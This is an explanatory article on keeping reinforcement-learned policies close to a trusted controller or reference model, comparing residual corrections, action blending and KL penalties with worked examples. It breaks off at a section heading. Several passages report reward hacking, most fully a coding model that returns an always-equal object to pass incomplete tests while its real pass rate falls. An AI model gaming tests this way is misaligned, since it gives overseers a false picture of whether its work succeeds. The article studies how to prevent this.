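# Anchoring learned policies to a trusted controller or reference model: what it protects and what it costs

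## What it means to anchor a learned policy, and what is traded

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system tries actions, a formula or program scores the results with a number called the reward, and training shifts the system towards actions that scored well. The result is a rule that takes in the current situation and returns an action, or a probability for each possible action. Machine-learning researchers call this rule a policy, while control engineers call it a controller. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026) treat the two words as synonyms in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*.

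Often a usable policy exists before reinforcement learning starts, such as a hand-written controller or a language model that already writes sensible text. People know roughly how it behaves and have some reason to trust it. Anchoring keeps the policy that reinforcement learning adjusts (the learned policy) close to the existing one (the trusted prior), while still letting training improve on it. The designer gives up some of the reward that unconstrained training might have found, in the hope of more predictable behaviour. Whether this trade is worthwhile depends a great deal on how good the prior is and on what exactly the designer wanted to protect.

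### A robot and a language model

In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm lower a block into the gap between two blocks standing on a table without knocking them over. The policy read the positions of the arm and the blocks and output a motion command. In simulation, the reward at each moment was the negative of the held block's distance from its goal, minus a weighted penalty for the tilt of the standing blocks. The trusted controller was a conventional, hand-written one. On the real robot, it succeeded in all 20 trials when the standing blocks were straight, but in only 2 of 20 when they were turned out of line. Adding a learned correction to the controller raised this to 15 of 20 after about three hours of practice.

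A language model also fits this description, though less obviously. It writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The situation is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the model's probabilities for each possible next token. The trusted prior is usually a frozen copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, called the reference model. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the problem up this way. The reward might come from people's ratings or from a program that checks answers. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) trained models to solve programming problems and rewarded them with the fraction of tests each solution passed.

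Neither reward measures exactly what the designers wanted. In the robot experiment, people judged success by looking at whether the blocks had stayed upright and ended in the right place. The formula of distances and angles only approximates that judgement, which makes it a proxy reward. The gap between a proxy and the real goal can be harmless, but Beigi and colleagues deliberately left their tests incomplete to see what would happen when it was not. Early in training, the model wrote an ordinary sort when asked to sort a list. Later it returned an object whose equality check always comes out true, which passes the test without sorting anything. The pass rate on the incomplete tests climbed to 0.86. On a complete set of tests that was not used in training, the pass rate peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12.

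### Why keep a prior at all

That collapse is the first reason. A proxy reward tends to agree with the designers' aims in the situations they had in mind when they wrote it, which are mostly situations that existing policies get into. Nobody has checked whether it agrees elsewhere. *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) starts from the observation that a reward which only rarely departs from the designers' real aims can still produce very bad behaviour, because training pushes the policy towards the cases where it departs. Reward models, which are networks trained to predict human preferences, have the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes language models that reach high scores on them with incoherent text.

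Reward functions for robots can also miss failures. In one task in *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026), a robot must fit a lid into an opening one edge at a time. *Res-HIL* counts shoving the lid straight through as a failure because it could damage the parts. A reward that checked only the lid's final position would have scored the shove as a success.

Exploration is also a danger, because a policy learning by trial and error on real hardware may try actions that cause damage. Johannink and colleagues found that their robot arm moved through a wider range of positions when it learned without the hand-written controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs* (2019) gives reducing unsafe exploration as one reason for adding a fixed controller. Before any learning, that controller brings the gripper to its goal in about ten time steps.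 A prior doesn't make exploration safe by itself, though. Iavorskaia and colleagues build the robot's learning on top of a frozen policy trained on human demonstrations, and they still have an operator ready to take over when a motion looks likely to cause damage.

Learning from scratch is also slow and unreliable. *Control Regularization for Reduced Variance Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Verma and colleagues, 2019) points out that complex control tasks can take millions of iterations, and that some training runs succeed while others fail only because their random starting values differ. *Residual Policy Learning* (Silver, Allen and colleagues, 2018) describes simulated manipulation tasks that reinforcement learning could not solve alone but could solve on top of an imperfect controller. The problem is worse for language models, because a model with random weights would practically never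 write a program that passes a test, and so would have nothing to learn from.

Starting training from the prior helps early on, but it doesn't keep the policy close to the prior later. Cheng and colleagues tested this on a pole-balancing task by first training policies to copy the controller, then continuing with reinforcement learning alone. These policies still varied widely from run to run and did worse than policies that stayed tied to the controller throughout training.

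### Three ways to tie the knot

Designers mostly use one of three anchors:

- Residual learning keeps a fixed controller running and adds a learned correction to each of its actions.
- Blending carries out a weighted average of the prior's action and the learned policy's action.
- A KL penalty lets the learned policy act on its own, but subtracts from its reward a charge that grows as its probabilities move away from those of the reference model.

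Residuals and blends come from robotics. The KL penalty is the usual choice for language models, but some are trained without it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025), which studies reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR, where a program checks the answers), includes such models in its comparisons.

### Safe in which sense?

Claims that an anchor makes a system safe run together two rather different ideas.

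In control engineering, a system is safe if it always stays within the designer's limits on, for example, joint angles or the distance to the car in front. Schoellig and colleagues build the definition on forward invariance. A set of states is forward invariant under a policy if every trajectory that starts in the set stays in it. If such a set lies within the limits, a system that starts there is safe. The definition covers the whole trajectory because an action can break no limit now and still make a later violation unavoidable. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, give the example of a car that approaches stopped traffic at speed. Accelerating breaks no limit at that moment, but it can put the car where braking can no longer prevent a crash.

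For a language model, we usually can't define such a region, and safety means keeping certain behaviors rare. If the trusted policy would almost never do something, the anchor should keep it about that rare after training. Cohen and colleagues require only that the trusted policy avoid the particular bad outcomes at issue, not that it be good at everything.

Neither kind of safety implies the other. Suppose a controller stops a car in 50 metres and there are 51 metres of road. A learned policy that brakes 5% less hard at every instant stays very close to the controller, but it needs 52.6 metres and crashes. A policy can also respect every limit while behaving quite unlike the prior. Safety in the language-model sense also depends on the reference model. If that model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of a hundred, anchoring to it will tend to preserve that behaviour along with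 the good ones. Bajcsy and Fisac would like chatbots to meet the control standard too. Their example is a child who asks for help heating food. The advice to use a bowl is harmless as text, but it leads to harm when the child puts a metal bowl in the microwave. Closeness to a reference model doesn't address that unless the reference model already specifies the right kind of bowl.

### What the designer gives up

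The other side of the trade is capability. It makes sense to measure this as the reward or task success that the learned policy achieves beyond what the prior achieves alone. Cheng and colleagues plot their results this way, with zero for a policy that equals the controller. By the same measure, the learned correction in the block experiment added nothing when the blocks stood straight, since the controller already succeeded every time, but added 13 successes in 20 trials when the blocks were not straight. The measured gain can depend on whether it is based on the proxy reward or the real goal. The coding model of Beigi and colleagues kept appearing to improve on the incomplete tests while its real pass rate fell.

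An anchor limits a policy's capability because it discourages distance from the reference whether or not the departure is an improvement, so it holds the policy back from clever solutions as well as exploits. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) finds that the effect depends on how capable the original model is. A KL penalty preserves the variety of a capable model's answers at some loss of training accuracy, but it can hinder learning when the original model is weak.

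### Measuring how far a policy has moved

All this talk of "near" and "far" needs a measure, and the choice of measure turns out to decide what the anchor protects.

The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one event. It ranges from 0 to 1. When there are only two possible outcomes, it is the amount of probability that has moved from one outcome to the other.

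KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) compares ratios of probabilities instead:

KL(learned to prior) = sum over outcomes of learned(x) × ln[ learned(x) / prior(x) ]

KL(learned to prior) averages the logarithm of how many times likelier the learned policy makes each outcome than the prior does, weighting each outcome by its probability under the learned policy. The logarithm is natural, so the result is in nats. It is zero when the policies are identical and has no upper limit. Swapping the two policies gives KL(prior to learned), which is generally a different number.

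Take a policy that can do either of two things, A or B, and suppose that training changes the probability of A in one of three ways:

| Probability of A, prior → learned | Total variation | KL(learned to prior) | KL(prior to learned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% → 50% | 0.10 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| one in a million → 10% | 0.10 | 1.056 | 0.105 |
| 10% → one in a million | 0.10 | 0.105 | 1.056 |

Total variation is the same in both cases, since ten percentage points have moved in each. But if A is something terrible, the second row is a disaster, while the first is a modest worsening of a policy that was already untrustworthy. KL(learned to prior) is about fifty times as large for the second row as for the first. If the prior had given A a probability of exactly zero, the divergence would be infinite.

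Cohen and colleagues prove that, under a cap on total variation, a reward-maximizing policy makes only reward-optimal actions more likely, even if the prior is perfectly trustworthy. Shifting a given amount of probability uses up the same amount of the cap whichever action receives it, so the policy shifts as much as it can to the top-scoring action. This is harmful if that action is an exploit. By Pinsker's inequality, which *TMPO* (2026) uses for a related purpose, total variation is at most the square root of half the KL divergence, so a small KL divergence implies a small total variation distance. A small total variation distance does not imply a small KL divergence, as the second row of the table shows.

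How rare an outcome stays depends on how far the policy may diverge from the prior. In the second row, a divergence of only about one nat raises an outcome's probability from one in a million to one in ten. Making an outcome certain when its prior probability is p takes at least ln(1/p) nats, which is 13.8 for one in a million. With 10 nats, a policy can make certain an outcome that would occur about once in 22,000 tries under the prior. For a language model, the divergence also adds up over the tokens of a response, so a divergence that is tiny per token may be large for the whole response.

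The two directions of KL penalize different mistakes. KL(learned to prior), often called reverse KL, heavily penalizes a policy for taking up something the prior would hardly ever do, but only lightly penalizes it for dropping something the prior did often. In the third row, the learned policy has almost abandoned a behaviour that made up a tenth of the prior's, and the penalty is only 0.105 nats. KL(prior to learned), or forward KL, penalizes dropped behaviours much more heavily. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, it becomes infinite when the learned policy gives zero probability to something the prior does, so the policy has to keep some probability on everything the prior does. *The Choice of Divergence* reports that training with reverse KL left a model with a single style of solution, while forward KL preserved several.

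So forward KL suits a designer who worries about lost variety, but it is a poor guard against new and dangerous behaviour. A policy that spends a tenth of its time on something the prior would never do has the same forward KL of 0.105 nats. KL(learned to prior) is the useful direction for keeping bad outcomes rare. If a report says only that a developer used "a KL penalty", without giving the direction, readers can't tell whether the penalty serves that purpose.

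Hand-written controllers need different treatment again, because they usually put all their probability on a single action in each situation. A policy that moves the arm even slightly differently is then infinitely far from the controller in KL divergence, and at the maximum distance of 1 in total variation. Robot anchors therefore tend to be based on the size of the change in the action itself. For instance, Iavorskaia and colleagues penalize the squared length of the learned correction.

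## How to add a learned correction to a fixed controller

In residual learning, a small neural network trained with reinforcement learning outputs a correction, which the robot adds to the controller's action. The controller's action keeps its full strength, whereas a weighted blend would scale it down.

### The algorithm

At every time step of training:

1. The controller reads the situation and outputs the action it would have taken anyway.
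2. The network reads the situation and outputs a correction, with some randomness so that the robot tries new things.
3. The robot executes the controller's action plus the correction.
4. The program stores the situation, the action, the reward and the next situation in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps that training can reuse many times.
5. Training draws a batch from the buffer and updates two networks. The critic, or value function, estimates the total future reward that follows an action. The correction network then shifts towards corrections that the critic scores higher.

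The controller never changes, and Silver and colleagues treat it as part of the environment. The learner picks a correction, and the world responds to the sum of that correction and the controller's action. Any standard reinforcement learning algorithm will therefore work, and the controller can be any program, including one that training could not adjust directly.

Corrections should start near zero, so that the robot begins by behaving like the controller. Silver and colleagues set the weights in the network's last layer to zero, which makes every initial correction exactly zero apart from exploration noise. The critic, however, starts out random and can make a good policy worse, so they trained it alone for a while before letting the correction change. Performance still dipped at first, then recovered. Recent methods use both steps. *Foresight Residual RL for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation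 with Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) starts from zero and trains only the critic for the first 10 iterations, then both networks for 300. When Iavorskaia and colleagues left out the zero start on a peg-insertion task, the robot still reached 100% success, but took 16 minutes instead of 8.

Researchers have changed their minds about whether the critic should score the correction alone or the sum of the correction and the controller's action. Johannink and colleagues stored and scored only the correction. This works if the controller is deterministic, always taking the same action in the same situation, because the critic can then learn the controller's part implicitly. But many controllers trained on human demonstrations choose at random between several reasonable actions, and a correction that suits one may ruin another. *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty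 Estimation* (Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two designs on a simulated block-lifting task. Both worked with a deterministic controller, but only the critic that scored the sum worked with a random one. The paper's method stores both the controller's action and the sum in the replay buffer.

If a limiter trims the command before it reaches the motors, the buffer also needs to store the policy's untrimmed choice. Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) warn in *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* against recording the trimmed command as though the policy had chosen it. Their paper is a proposal and has no residual results so far.

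### The two papers of 2018

Two groups proposed the method independently in 2018. Johannink and colleagues tested it on a real robot arm, using the block-insertion task described earlier. They split the reward into two parts. The controller handled the part that depends on the robot's own position, which suits ordinary feedback control. Reinforcement learning handled the part that depends on the objects the robot touches, where friction and contact are hard to model. After about eight thousand samples, the arm had learned to nudge misaligned blocks into place without tipping them, which is hard to program by hand. Reinforcement learning without the controller learned more slowly and ended up performing worse.

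Silver and colleagues used six simulated tasks, each with a controller that fell short for a different reason. Five of them have success rates:

| Task | Why the controller fell short | Controller alone | With correction | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a block to a target | Its planner was coarse | about 50% | about 100% | about 100% |
| Push a slippery block | It expected over five times the friction | about 45% | about 100% | about 100% |
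| Pick up a block and place it | Badly tuned, so the arm oscillated | about 50% | about 100% | about 100%, with nearly ten times the data |
| Drag a block with a hook | Sensor noise | about 15% | about 80% | failed |
| Drag odd objects with a hook over hidden bumps | It expected a cube on a flat table | about 55% | just under 80% | failed |

In the sixth task, the controller planned with a learned model of the physics. Adding the correction improved on the controller's performance and matched that of learning from scratch, while using less data.

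The paper also tested whether the controller helps only by guiding exploration. It used a baseline in which the controller supplied some of the exploratory actions but was not part of the final policy. This baseline did better than learning from scratch on the easier tasks but did poorly on the noisy hook task, where the residual version reached 80%. So adding the controller to every action seems to make the learning problem itself easier, at least on that task.

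### Why an unlimited correction can cancel the controller

If the corrections can be large enough, the learned policy can do anything that a policy without a controller could do. When the highest-scoring action in some situation is a and the controller outputs c, a correction of a − c produces a, whatever c is. The best achievable reward is therefore the same with or without the controller. The controller does affect where training starts and which situations the robot sees during training.

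Even a correction limited to the same range as the controller's commands can cancel the controller entirely. If both run from −1 to 1, the correction can bring any command to zero. To replace any command with any other in that range, the correction must run from −2 to 2.

Johannink and colleagues demonstrated this cancellation and counted it as an advantage. In simulation, they added a constant error to the command and gradually increased it. The controller's performance collapsed, while the residual policy's stayed level because the learned part had cancelled the error. But training would remove a deliberate precaution in the same way if the precaution reduced reward. For example, if a controller halves an arm's speed whenever someone stands nearby, and the reward counts only finished parts, the best correction adds the missing speed back.

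Silver and colleagues view the learned part as a correction when the controller is nearly right, but if the controller is poor, they view its actions only as "hints" for exploration.

An uncapped correction can also make a working controller fail. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks*, Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019) had a real robot arm plug in three kinds of connector. With the socket's position known exactly, the hand-written controller succeeded in 100%, 100% and 52% of trials. They then used two standard algorithms to train corrections from camera images. The first achieved 100% on all three connectors, but the second got 0%, 52% and 0%. The second algorithm's outputs tended towards the extremes of the allowed range, which may partly explain the failures. Both used the same controller and residual structure, so the structure alone cannot have provided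 much protection.

The controller blocked one exploit in these experiments. The reward measured how closely the camera image matched a picture of the plugged-in connector. Without a controller, the arm sometimes learned to move down in front of or behind the socket, which looked about right in the image. The controller prevented this by pulling the arm sideways towards the socket, but that depended on the learned correction not pushing back hard enough.

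### Making the tie bind

The direct remedy is to cap the correction. In more recent work, the trusted prior is usually a policy trained to imitate demonstrations, called the base policy. *Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2024) squashes each coordinate of the correction to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by a cap, α. With α = 0.1, no coordinate of the executed action can differ from the base policy's by more than 0.1. An action with seven coordinates can still move a Euclidean distance of up to 0.1 × √7, or about 0.26, so it matters whether a quoted cap applies to each coordinate or to the whole action.

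Yuan and colleagues tested eight simulated tasks that gave a reward only for success. Base policies of one type succeeded between 15% and 78% of the time, and adding capped corrections raised success to nearly 100% on all eight tasks. Uncapped corrections did poorly with these base policies, and with a second, stronger type they improved only three of six tasks. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to exploration, because large random corrections make nearly every attempt fail in a task that needs precision, leaving the learner almost no successes to learn from. The capped policies also kept the smooth motion of the demonstrations, even though the reward did not score smoothness, while policies trained by reinforcement learning alone moved jerkily.

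The useful caps varied a lot between tasks. On a chair-pushing task, any cap from 0.1 to 0.5 led to similar final success, while on a block-stacking task the range was 0.03 to 0.1. Yuan and colleagues usually start with a cap near the typical size of the actions in the demonstrations and adjust from there. They set one cap at 0.8, which hardly anchors the policy. So knowing that a developer "bounded" the correction tells us little unless we also know the cap.

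Small corrections can also add up. If each one can shift a gripper by 1 mm, 200 steps can carry it 200 mm off course unless the base policy steers back. The controller of Schoettler and colleagues does this by commanding a movement equal to the distance from the target times a factor k. A steady correction of 1 mm per step can then hold an ideal arm only 1/k mm from the target, which is 1 mm sideways (k = 1) and 3.3 mm vertically (k = 0.3). The same cap on corrections therefore keeps the arm much closer to its intended course when the base controller corrects its own errors, though proving that a physical system stays stable also requires a model of its dynamics.

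Yuan and colleagues also introduce the correction gradually. Early in training, the robot mostly executes the base action alone. The probability of adding the correction rises linearly from 0 to 1 over a set number of steps, which ranged from 30,000 to 8 million. A schedule that was too short could make training fail completely, while a long one only slowed it down.

Dodeja and colleagues instead explore only where the base policy is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by how far the current situation lies from the training data, or by how much several copies of the base policy disagree. When uncertainty is below a threshold, the robot executes the base action alone. This goes wrong when confidence is a poor guide to correctness. On two kitchen tasks whose training data included aimless play, using the disagreement measure improved on the base policy, but using the distance measure did not.

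By the end of training, the schedule reaches a probability of 1 and the uncertainty threshold decays to zero, so the correction applies everywhere. When Dodeja and colleagues kept the threshold constant, the policy could not improve much on the base policy's performance. The schedule and threshold make learning safer and faster, but only the cap keeps the policy near its prior in a finished system.

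Some systems from 2026 keep a permanent switch. Two of them correct vision-language-action models (VLAs), large networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot motion. In *Find Something You Can't Do* (2026), the robot falls back to the frozen VLA whenever the critic doesn't predict enough benefit from the correction. *ReCoVLA* (2026) turns on a correction only when a detector recognises a known type of failure with enough confidence. A third system, *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026), corrects an imitation-trained policy that takes no written instruction, and trains its switch to detect when a human supervisor would soon have stepped in. A switch limits how often the policy departs from the prior but not how far, so a designer may well want a cap too. The switch is also only as reliable as whatever operates it, and a critic that overrates an exploit will turn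 on the correction that produces it.

### Results on imitation-trained policies

An alternative to learning a correction is to keep training the base policy. Alakuijala, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues (2021), in *Residual Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations*, tried both on seven simulated tasks. Fine-tuning the whole network with an untrained critic destroyed what it had learned from demonstrations, and success fell to nearly 0%. Training a correction on top of a frozen copy caused at most a small dip in success before it rose.

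On real robots the record is more mixed. Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed 20 to 45 minutes of practice per task. Whenever the human operator took over, the program subtracted the base policy's action from the human's and trained the correction to match the difference. They compared this with residual learning without human help, which they gave five times as many demonstrations:

| Task | Base policy (20 demonstrations) | With correction and human help | Base policy (100 demonstrations) | With correction, no human help |
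|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a peg, easy version | 36% | 100% | 84% | 4% |
| Insert a peg, hard version | 28% | 96% | 60% | 0% |
| Fit a lid edge by edge | 44% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Route a cable, two cameras | 46% | 88% | 80% | 0% |
| Route a cable, three cameras | 70% | 100% | 92% | 0% |

The last column shows that a frozen base policy does not guarantee a minimum level of performance. The robot almost always failed in those runs, even though the base policy was still in place. Human takeovers alone were not enough either. When the team removed the imitation of human corrections, the zero start and the penalty for behaviour that led to a takeover, success ended between 0% and 24%.

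This doesn't show that residual learning always needs a person. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (Ankile, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method in the last column and used it to train a humanoid robot with five-fingered hands entirely in the real world, rewarding only success. A rival group tested the method on different tasks with a short training budget, which could explain much of the gap.

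The lid task gives some evidence that a residual can preserve behaviour the designers care about. Iavorskaia and colleagues also trained a whole policy with human help and no frozen base. That policy inserted the lid every time, but in 16% of trials it shoved the lid straight through. The residual policy followed the proper order in every trial, but it took 6.0 seconds per success, close to the base policy's 6.8, while the whole policy took 2.0.

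Results on VLAs are mostly good. *Object-Centric Residual RL for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real VLA Enhancement* (2026) trained corrections only in simulation, then used them on a real arm, where they raised average success over five tasks from 42% to 76%. *ViTaR* (2026) added corrections based on touch and raised average success on seven simulated tasks from 30.7% to 61.3%. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) used two arms and two 20-joint hands. It compressed each hand's motion into nine numbers and applied a capped correction to those, so the learner could explore only coordinated hand movements. This restricts the direction of a correction as well as its size. All five real tasks reached 20 successes in 20 trials, although demonstrations and human corrections contributed to that result. With only 20 trials per task, the true failure rate on each task could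 still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence.

Averages like these can hide new failures. *CereVLA* (2026) runs the original and the corrected policy from the same starting conditions and separately counts failures that became successes (recovery) and successes that became failures (harm). A rise in success rate from 70% to 80% could mean 10% recovery and no harm, or 25% recovery and 15% harm. That difference matters a lot to someone who had good reasons to trust the original policy.

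*Object-Centric Residual RL* also retrained the VLA on runs that included the corrections, and the VLA's own success rate went up. But retraining moves the anchor, so if a team trains new corrections around the new VLA with the same cap, the result may be up to two caps away from the policy people originally trusted, and further after each round.

### What a cap costs when the base policy is badly wrong

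If the right action lies further from the base action than the cap allows, the learned policy cannot take it, however long it trains. *Residual RL-MPC for Robust Microrobotic Cell Pushing Under Time-Varying Flow* (2026) gives an example in which a microrobot pushes a cell through moving fluid. With the correction capped at 5% of maximum speed, the robot could not make up for the drift and often failed. A cap of 15% worked best. At 30% the robot became less reliable again, apparently because it sometimes over-corrected. The cap therefore has to be large enough to correct the base controller's errors, even if a cautious designer would prefer a smaller one.

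A base policy can have a low success rate even when its errors are small. In one task from Yuan and colleagues, a robot must insert a peg into a hole with 3 mm of clearance. The base policy succeeded only 15% of the time, but adding a capped correction made it nearly perfect. In *DreamVLA* (2026), a humanoid's motion controller never succeeded in picking up an object, and in one recorded run it tipped a mustard bottle off the counter. Small corrections were enough to keep the bottle in the hand. The success rate doesn't show how large the cap needs to be, because near misses and hopeless attempts both count as failures. The differences that Iavorskaia and colleagues compute between human and base actions would be a better guide, since they directly measure how far the base policy is from what a person would have done.

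A learned correction can fix imprecise movements more easily than wrong choices of action. If the base policy reaches for the wrong object, a correction of a few millimetres won't redirect it. *ViTaR* doubled its VLA's success rate in simulation but reached only 48.3% on physical tasks, and attributes that limit to the frozen model's choice of actions. Yes-or-no commands raise a similar problem. Schaffer and colleagues plan to let the base policy alone open and close the gripper at first, so if it lets go too early, the correction can't prevent that.

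A weak base policy also slows learning. *Robust Online Residual Refinement via Koopman-Guided Dynamics Modeling* (2025) compared base policies trained for 100 and 3,000 steps on a lamp-assembly task. Corrections added to the better policy learned faster and reached higher final performance. A tight cap on the correction creates another difficulty, which *What Makes Value Learning Efficient in Residual Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) traces to the critic. The critic scores the sum of the base action and the correction, so when the correction is a small part of that sum, the critic can hardly distinguish a good correction from a bad one.

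## How to blend learned and prior actions, and how much weight to give each

Unlike a residual, a blend shrinks the controller's action to make room for the learned one. In the version that Cheng and colleagues call control regularization, or CORE-RL, the robot executes at every time step

executed action = (learned action + λ × prior action) / (1 + λ)

The mixing weight is λ. At λ = 0 the learned policy acts alone, at λ = 1 the learned policy and the prior each get half the weight, and at λ = 4 the prior gets 80%. Some papers use λ for the prior's share and others use it for the learned action's share, so a λ of 0.8 can mean a tight anchor in one paper and a loose one in another.

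Training works much as it does for a residual policy, with the controller fixed. The controller also keeps running after training, because the finished system blends its actions with those of the learned policy.

Averaging a learned action with a prior one works only if the values between them are also sensible actions, as with steering angles. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, point out that if each motor command has a simple range, the average of two permitted commands is also permitted. But a permitted action can still be a bad one. If the prior steers left around a tree and the learned policy steers right, the average hits the tree. Rana, Dasagi and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Controller Fusion*, list this problem among the limitations of their own blend. Language models need a different anchor because there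 is no halfway point between two words.

Blending limits how far the executed action can be from the prior's only if the learned action is bounded. The two differ by (learned action − prior action)/(1 + λ). If the learned and prior actions both range from −1 to 1, they can differ by at most 2, so λ = 4 keeps the executed action within 0.4 of the prior's.

### Why averaging counts as regularization

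Regularization usually means adding a penalty to whatever training optimizes. Averaging two actions doesn't look like that, but Lemma 1 of Cheng and colleagues connects them. In each situation, the blend is the action u that minimizes

(u − learned action)² + λ × (u − prior action)²

The proof in one dimension takes a line. Setting the derivative to zero gives (u − learned) + λ(u − prior) = 0, and solving for u gives the blend formula. With several action coordinates, the lemma divides the squared distances by the exploration noise, so that a deviation counts for more in a coordinate where the learner explores little. The answer is the same blend. (For Gaussian policies with equal, fixed noise, squared distance is proportional to KL divergence, which makes this a relative of the KL penalty.)

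The lemma also has a second form, in which the blend is the action closest to the learned one within some distance of the prior's. That distance is the gap between the two actions divided by 1 + λ, so it grows with the gap instead of acting as a fixed cap. At λ = 4, the blend is 0.2 units from the prior's action when the learned action is 1 unit away, and 2 units from it when the learned action is 10 units away.

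The lemma covers only how to compromise between a given learned action and the prior action, so it does not make blending equivalent to training with a penalty. When Cheng and colleagues trained a pole-balancing policy directly on the penalized objective, it earned less reward than the blend, and its results still varied a lot from run to run.

### Less variance, more bias

Theorem 1 describes how blending reduces the policy's variance across training runs, which is how much the policy would differ if someone repeated training with different random numbers. The prior is identical in every run, so all the variation comes from the learned action, which the blend multiplies by 1/(1 + λ). Variance scales with the square of that factor, so blending multiplies it by 1/(1 + λ)². At λ = 4, the variance is a twenty-fifth of what it would be without the prior.

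This holds for a single small update from the same policy with equally noisy data. The final policies of complete training runs won't necessarily be 25 times less variable. A learner that produces larger actions to make up for the scaling can bring some of the variance back.

Blending also shrinks exploration noise within a run. Cao and colleagues show that a Gaussian policy stays Gaussian after blending, with its variance multiplied by the square of the learned action's share. At λ = 4, the robot's random deviations are a fifth as large, which makes exploration gentler but distant improvements harder to find.

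Blending biases the executed action toward the prior's action. If the learned policy settles on the best action, the executed action still misses it by λ/(1 + λ) of the prior's error. At λ = 4, that is 80%, however long training continues.

### The best weight in one dimension

We can calculate how to balance the two effects using only the blend formula from Cheng and colleagues, though their paper doesn't include this calculation.

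Suppose some situation has a single best action. The learned action is right on average but varies around the best one with variance σ². The prior always misses by Δ. The executed action's error is then (random error + λΔ)/(1 + λ), and squaring and averaging gives

mean squared error = (σ² + λ²Δ²) / (1 + λ)²

The derivative is zero when λΔ² = σ², so the best weight is λ = σ²/Δ². The error at that weight is σ²Δ²/(σ² + Δ²), which is always smaller than both σ² (learning alone) and Δ² (the prior alone). With σ = 2 and Δ = 1:

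| λ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 (learning alone) | 4.00 |
| 1 | 1.25 |
| 2 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 0.85 |
| Prior alone | 1.00 |

So blending a noisy learner with a mediocre controller can work better than using either alone. When the learner's noise exceeds the prior's error, putting too much weight on the prior does less harm than putting too little. Here, any λ above 4 raises the error by at most 0.2 over its minimum, whereas any λ below 1.5 makes the blend worse than running the prior alone.

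The formula predicts that the anchor should loosen as data accumulate. If the learner's variance falls in proportion to the amount of data, the same example develops like this:

| Data | σ² | Best λ | Error at best λ | Error if λ stays at 4 | Error of learning alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 4 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.00 |
| 4× | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| 16× | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.25 |

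The anchor at first cuts the learner's error to a fifth but eventually more than doubles it. A worse prior should also get less weight. Raising Δ from 1 to 2 in the first row lowers the best λ from 4 to 1.

To use the formula, a designer needs estimates of σ² and Δ². The designer can estimate σ² by training several policies with different random seeds and comparing their actions in the same situations. Δ² is harder to estimate because nobody knows the best action. A rough estimate is the squared gap between the prior's action and the average action of n trained policies, which is too high by σ²/n on average. This estimate also relies on the trained policies being right on average, which they are not if they have all found the same exploit.

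The formula is a risky guide to safety because "best" here means best according to the proxy reward. A precaution that lowers that reward, such as slowing the arm near people, counts as error. Δ is then large in exactly the situations that call for the precaution, and the formula loosens the anchor there. Squared error also penalizes braking too late no more than braking too early. A designer should therefore set the weight above σ²/Δ² wherever a bad action could do damage.

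*GAC* (2026) applies similar reasoning to language models. It mixes training signals from supervised fine-tuning (imitating given responses) and reinforcement learning, and derives the weight by minimizing a mean squared error that depends on noise and on disagreement between the signals. The raw estimate of this weight can jump, so the method also smooths it over time, pulls it towards a preset schedule and caps each change. The paper credits its gains to the formula and these adjustments together.

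### A flaw in the bias bound

In the bias half of Theorem 1, Cheng and colleagues bound the total variation distance between the blend and the optimal policy by λ/(1 + λ) times the distance between the prior and the optimal policy. Their proof has a problem that they don't discuss.

In Appendix B of the paper, the blended policy's probabilities are a weighted sum of the learned policy's and the prior's. A robot following that policy would choose randomly between the learned action and the prior's at each step, with the weights as the odds. CORE-RL instead executes a weighted average of the two actions. Suppose the prior's action is 0, the learned action is 1 and λ = 4, which gives the prior four-fifths of the weight. Choosing randomly would produce 0 four times out of five and 1 the rest of the time, while averaging produces 0.2 every time, an action neither policy would have chosen.

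Total variation distance is very sensitive to this difference. A Gaussian policy gives any single action zero probability, so its distance from a hand-written controller that outputs one action per state is always 1, the maximum. Averaging the two actions only narrows the Gaussian and moves its centre, so the distance is still 1 at λ = 4, although according to the proof it should fall to 0.2.

Both bounds can fail as a result:

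- If the optimal policy always takes action 1, the prior always takes 0 and the learner has settled on 1, the blend always takes 0.2. Its distance from the optimal policy is 1, above the supposed maximum of 0.8.
- If the optimal policy is Gaussian with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and the learner has mean 5 and standard deviation 0.5, the blend matches the optimal policy exactly. The distance is 0, below the supposed minimum of 0.8.

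The practical advice still holds if we measure bias in units of action. In the one-dimensional example, the factor λ/(1 + λ) is correct for a learner that settles on the best action. The variance half of the theorem is unaffected. But the theorem is not evidence that behaviour the prior never shows will stay improbable, because a robot that actually flipped the coin would satisfy the bound while executing the learned action at full strength on one step in five.

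### Which action gets the credit

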